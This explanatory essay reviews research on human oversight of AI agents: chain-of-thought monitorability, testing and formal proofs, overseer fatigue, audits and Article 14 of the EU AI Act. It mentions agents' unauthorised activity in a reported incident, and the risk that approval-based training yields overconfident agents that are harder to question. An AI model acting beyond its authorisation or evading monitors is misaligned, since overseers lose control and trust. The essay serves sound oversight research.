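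A text that faithfully reflects a model's calculation may still be too long or too technical to monitor easily, and an unfaithful text may still mention a dangerous plan. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore treats the step from the model's calculation to the text and the step from the text to the monitor as separate links, each with its own limits.

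The first of Davies and Bearman's conditions has become less secure. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and stated in its documentation, which Davies and Bearman quote, that the model "shows a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI also reported that Astra could complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. According to press reports, Astra's design lets it do more reasoning internally, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models but still readable and informative, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

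Monitoring may still be useful despite a decrease. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught its agents' unauthorised activity in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, if the monitoring had been running. But outsiders can't easily judge how large the decrease is, because developers rely mainly on private tests. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish five measures, one for each condition. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of the five but not all.

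Even faithful reasoning gives an overseer less than Rasmussen wanted operators to have, because it explains one decision at a time. The designer of the tank valve could say what the valve would do at any water level, but nobody can tell from an agent's reasoning about one library how the agent will treat the next one.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

People may also fail to use a true explanation. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, conclude from earlier studies that explanations have limited effect and do not guarantee that people understand a system or intervene reliably. Mitchell and colleagues report that people rarely study explanations in detail. An explanation can also do harm, by increasing misplaced trust or by settling the matter for people before they have formed their own opinion. Both papers summarise this research without giving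 effect sizes, so they are better evidence that explanations often disappoint than of how much explanations help or harm.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, had experts try to oversee an AI system that marked student tests. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists received two exercises with 41 answers each, along with the AI's marks and a sample solution. They had 20 minutes to check the marks, or just under 15 seconds per answer.

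The participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. They also wanted to know exactly what their job was and how the AI arrived at its marks. Faas and colleagues were collecting ideas for better displays, so the workshops are evidence of what overseers want and how they experience the work, but not of how many wrong marks they catch.

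An explanation probably helps most when it makes checking a result quicker than doing the task again. Suppose the AI awards two points because the student "named both causes". The overseer still has to read the whole answer to check this. If the AI also marks the two sentences it relied on, the overseer need only read those to see that the second doesn't name a cause. One person interviewed for *Level Up!* used AI comments on code similarly, sometimes going to where a comment appeared and reaching their own conclusion.

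### Checking the results with tests and proofs

If an agent's work is so hard to follow, people could check only what it produces. Sumner did much of his checking this way. Willison (2026) points out on his blog that Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so the tests that had checked the old version could also check the new one. The tests made over a million checks on each of the three operating systems for which Sumner gives figures. Sumner accepted the new code after he had made sure that the tests were really running and every test had passed on all platforms.

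Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has used the new version since June 2026. Sumner reports that Claude Code now starts 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". His account is a good argument for checking results, though he works for Anthropic, which sells the agent.

It was also an unusually favourable case, because the old version already defined what the new one should do. Someone who asks an agent for an entirely new program also has to decide what to test. If they leave that to the agent, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests.

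Tests also cover only the situations that somebody thought of. The old version of Bun had extensive tests but still crashed and leaked memory. Many of these faults came from using memory after the program had released it, or from never releasing it. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler rejects many such mistakes. In code that follows Rust's safety rules, nobody has to think of the situation in which the mistake would cause a crash. The new version still contained some code outside those rules, which Sumner planned to reduce.

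A formal proof extends this idea from one type of mistake to everything a program is supposed to do. It shows mathematically that the program meets a specification, an exact statement of the required behaviour. A computer can check the proof, so people don't need to understand how an agent found it or even how the program works.

People who rely on a proof that a program meets its specification still need to get the specification right. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that it return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass, since an empty list contains nothing out of order. To notice the gap, a person has to think about what the program is for. A proof can therefore relieve people of following each step, but they still have to understand the program's purpose, as Rasmussen's operators did.

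Mitchell and colleagues doubt that checking results is enough for agents. Developers build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can test every possible sequence of actions beforehand. They conclude that people have to assess an agent's actions while it is running. This objection is strong when an agent can send money or delete data, because the first visible result may be damage that nobody can undo. It is weaker for a project like Sumner's, in which agents could make mistakes for days before anyone relied on the code.

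### Whether better oversight can be designed

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. They base this on Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* and on recent research into how people use AI.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a further danger that Rasmussen's operators did not face. When an operator overruled a controller, the controller stayed the same, but AI companies often train models on people's reactions, including whether they approve of an answer. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, training could produce agents that sound more confident and are harder to question. The warning is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible effect and have not measured it.

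Mitchell and colleagues discuss three objections. The first is that people may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as it goes. The second objection is that better displays and records may solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that no display prevents exhaustion after hours of approving requests. The third is that developers may make models so reliable that nobody needs to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that existing rules require oversight now.

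The reply about search engines is only partly convincing. Coding agents are new, and some of the fatigue may come from clumsy software that asks for approval too often. Developers could make agents ask less often and save people's attention for actions that matter, as Mitchell and colleagues themselves propose. They also want people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and to regularly do some of the work without AI. Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer finds them.

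Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful that organisations can design effective oversight. They also cite Bainbridge, and they take the idea that risk management involves several layers, from staff up to government, from Rasmussen's 1997 paper. They don't cite that paper for his requirement that operators know the designer's reasons.

They describe oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and then monitor the effects. To monitor the system, overseers need information that is available, that they can notice and that they interpret correctly. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and an action that will work in the situation.

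Different people can also run this loop at different speeds. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, an AI system checks brain scans for bleeding. A radiologist corrects a wrong result for one patient, while a safety officer looks at results from many patients and may find a pattern of errors that no single scan would reveal. The organisation can then restrict the system to certain patients or ask the developer to change it. This reduces the burden on the radiologist, but it doesn't help a patient whose wrong result nobody caught in time.

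Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a form and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling in the form showed that each of two overseers might leave a problem for the other to handle. The form can therefore expose badly organised oversight before it is put into practice, but it doesn't show that the overseers will catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made up of several agents, so their position is closer to that of Mitchell and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest.

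Bodkin and colleagues propose checking the overseers' understanding directly. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without an AI's help. If they could not, the company would pause any release that depended on the work. If a quarter of all projects would fail, auditing 17 chosen at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

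The questions would cover the design, the code and the results. No one would have to explain the model's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands. Even a scheme intended to enforce human understanding therefore has to leave out many of the reasons for a system's behavior that Rasmussen wanted operators to know.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law requires human oversight for AI systems that it classes as high-risk because they could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. Overseers must also be able to:

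- watch for signs that something is wrong
- interpret the system's output correctly
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automation
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- intervene in the system's operation.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

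Like Rasmussen's requirement, Article 14 links the power to overrule a system with an understanding of it. But a person can know a system's capabilities and limits without knowing why it acts as it does, and the developer of a trained model may be able to explain only its capabilities and limits. For example, a bank clerk who knows that a credit-scoring system is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country could set aside such a customer's score without knowing how the system calculated it.

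Bodkin and colleagues criticise the article for not specifying how much overseers have to understand. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it each time they have to decide.
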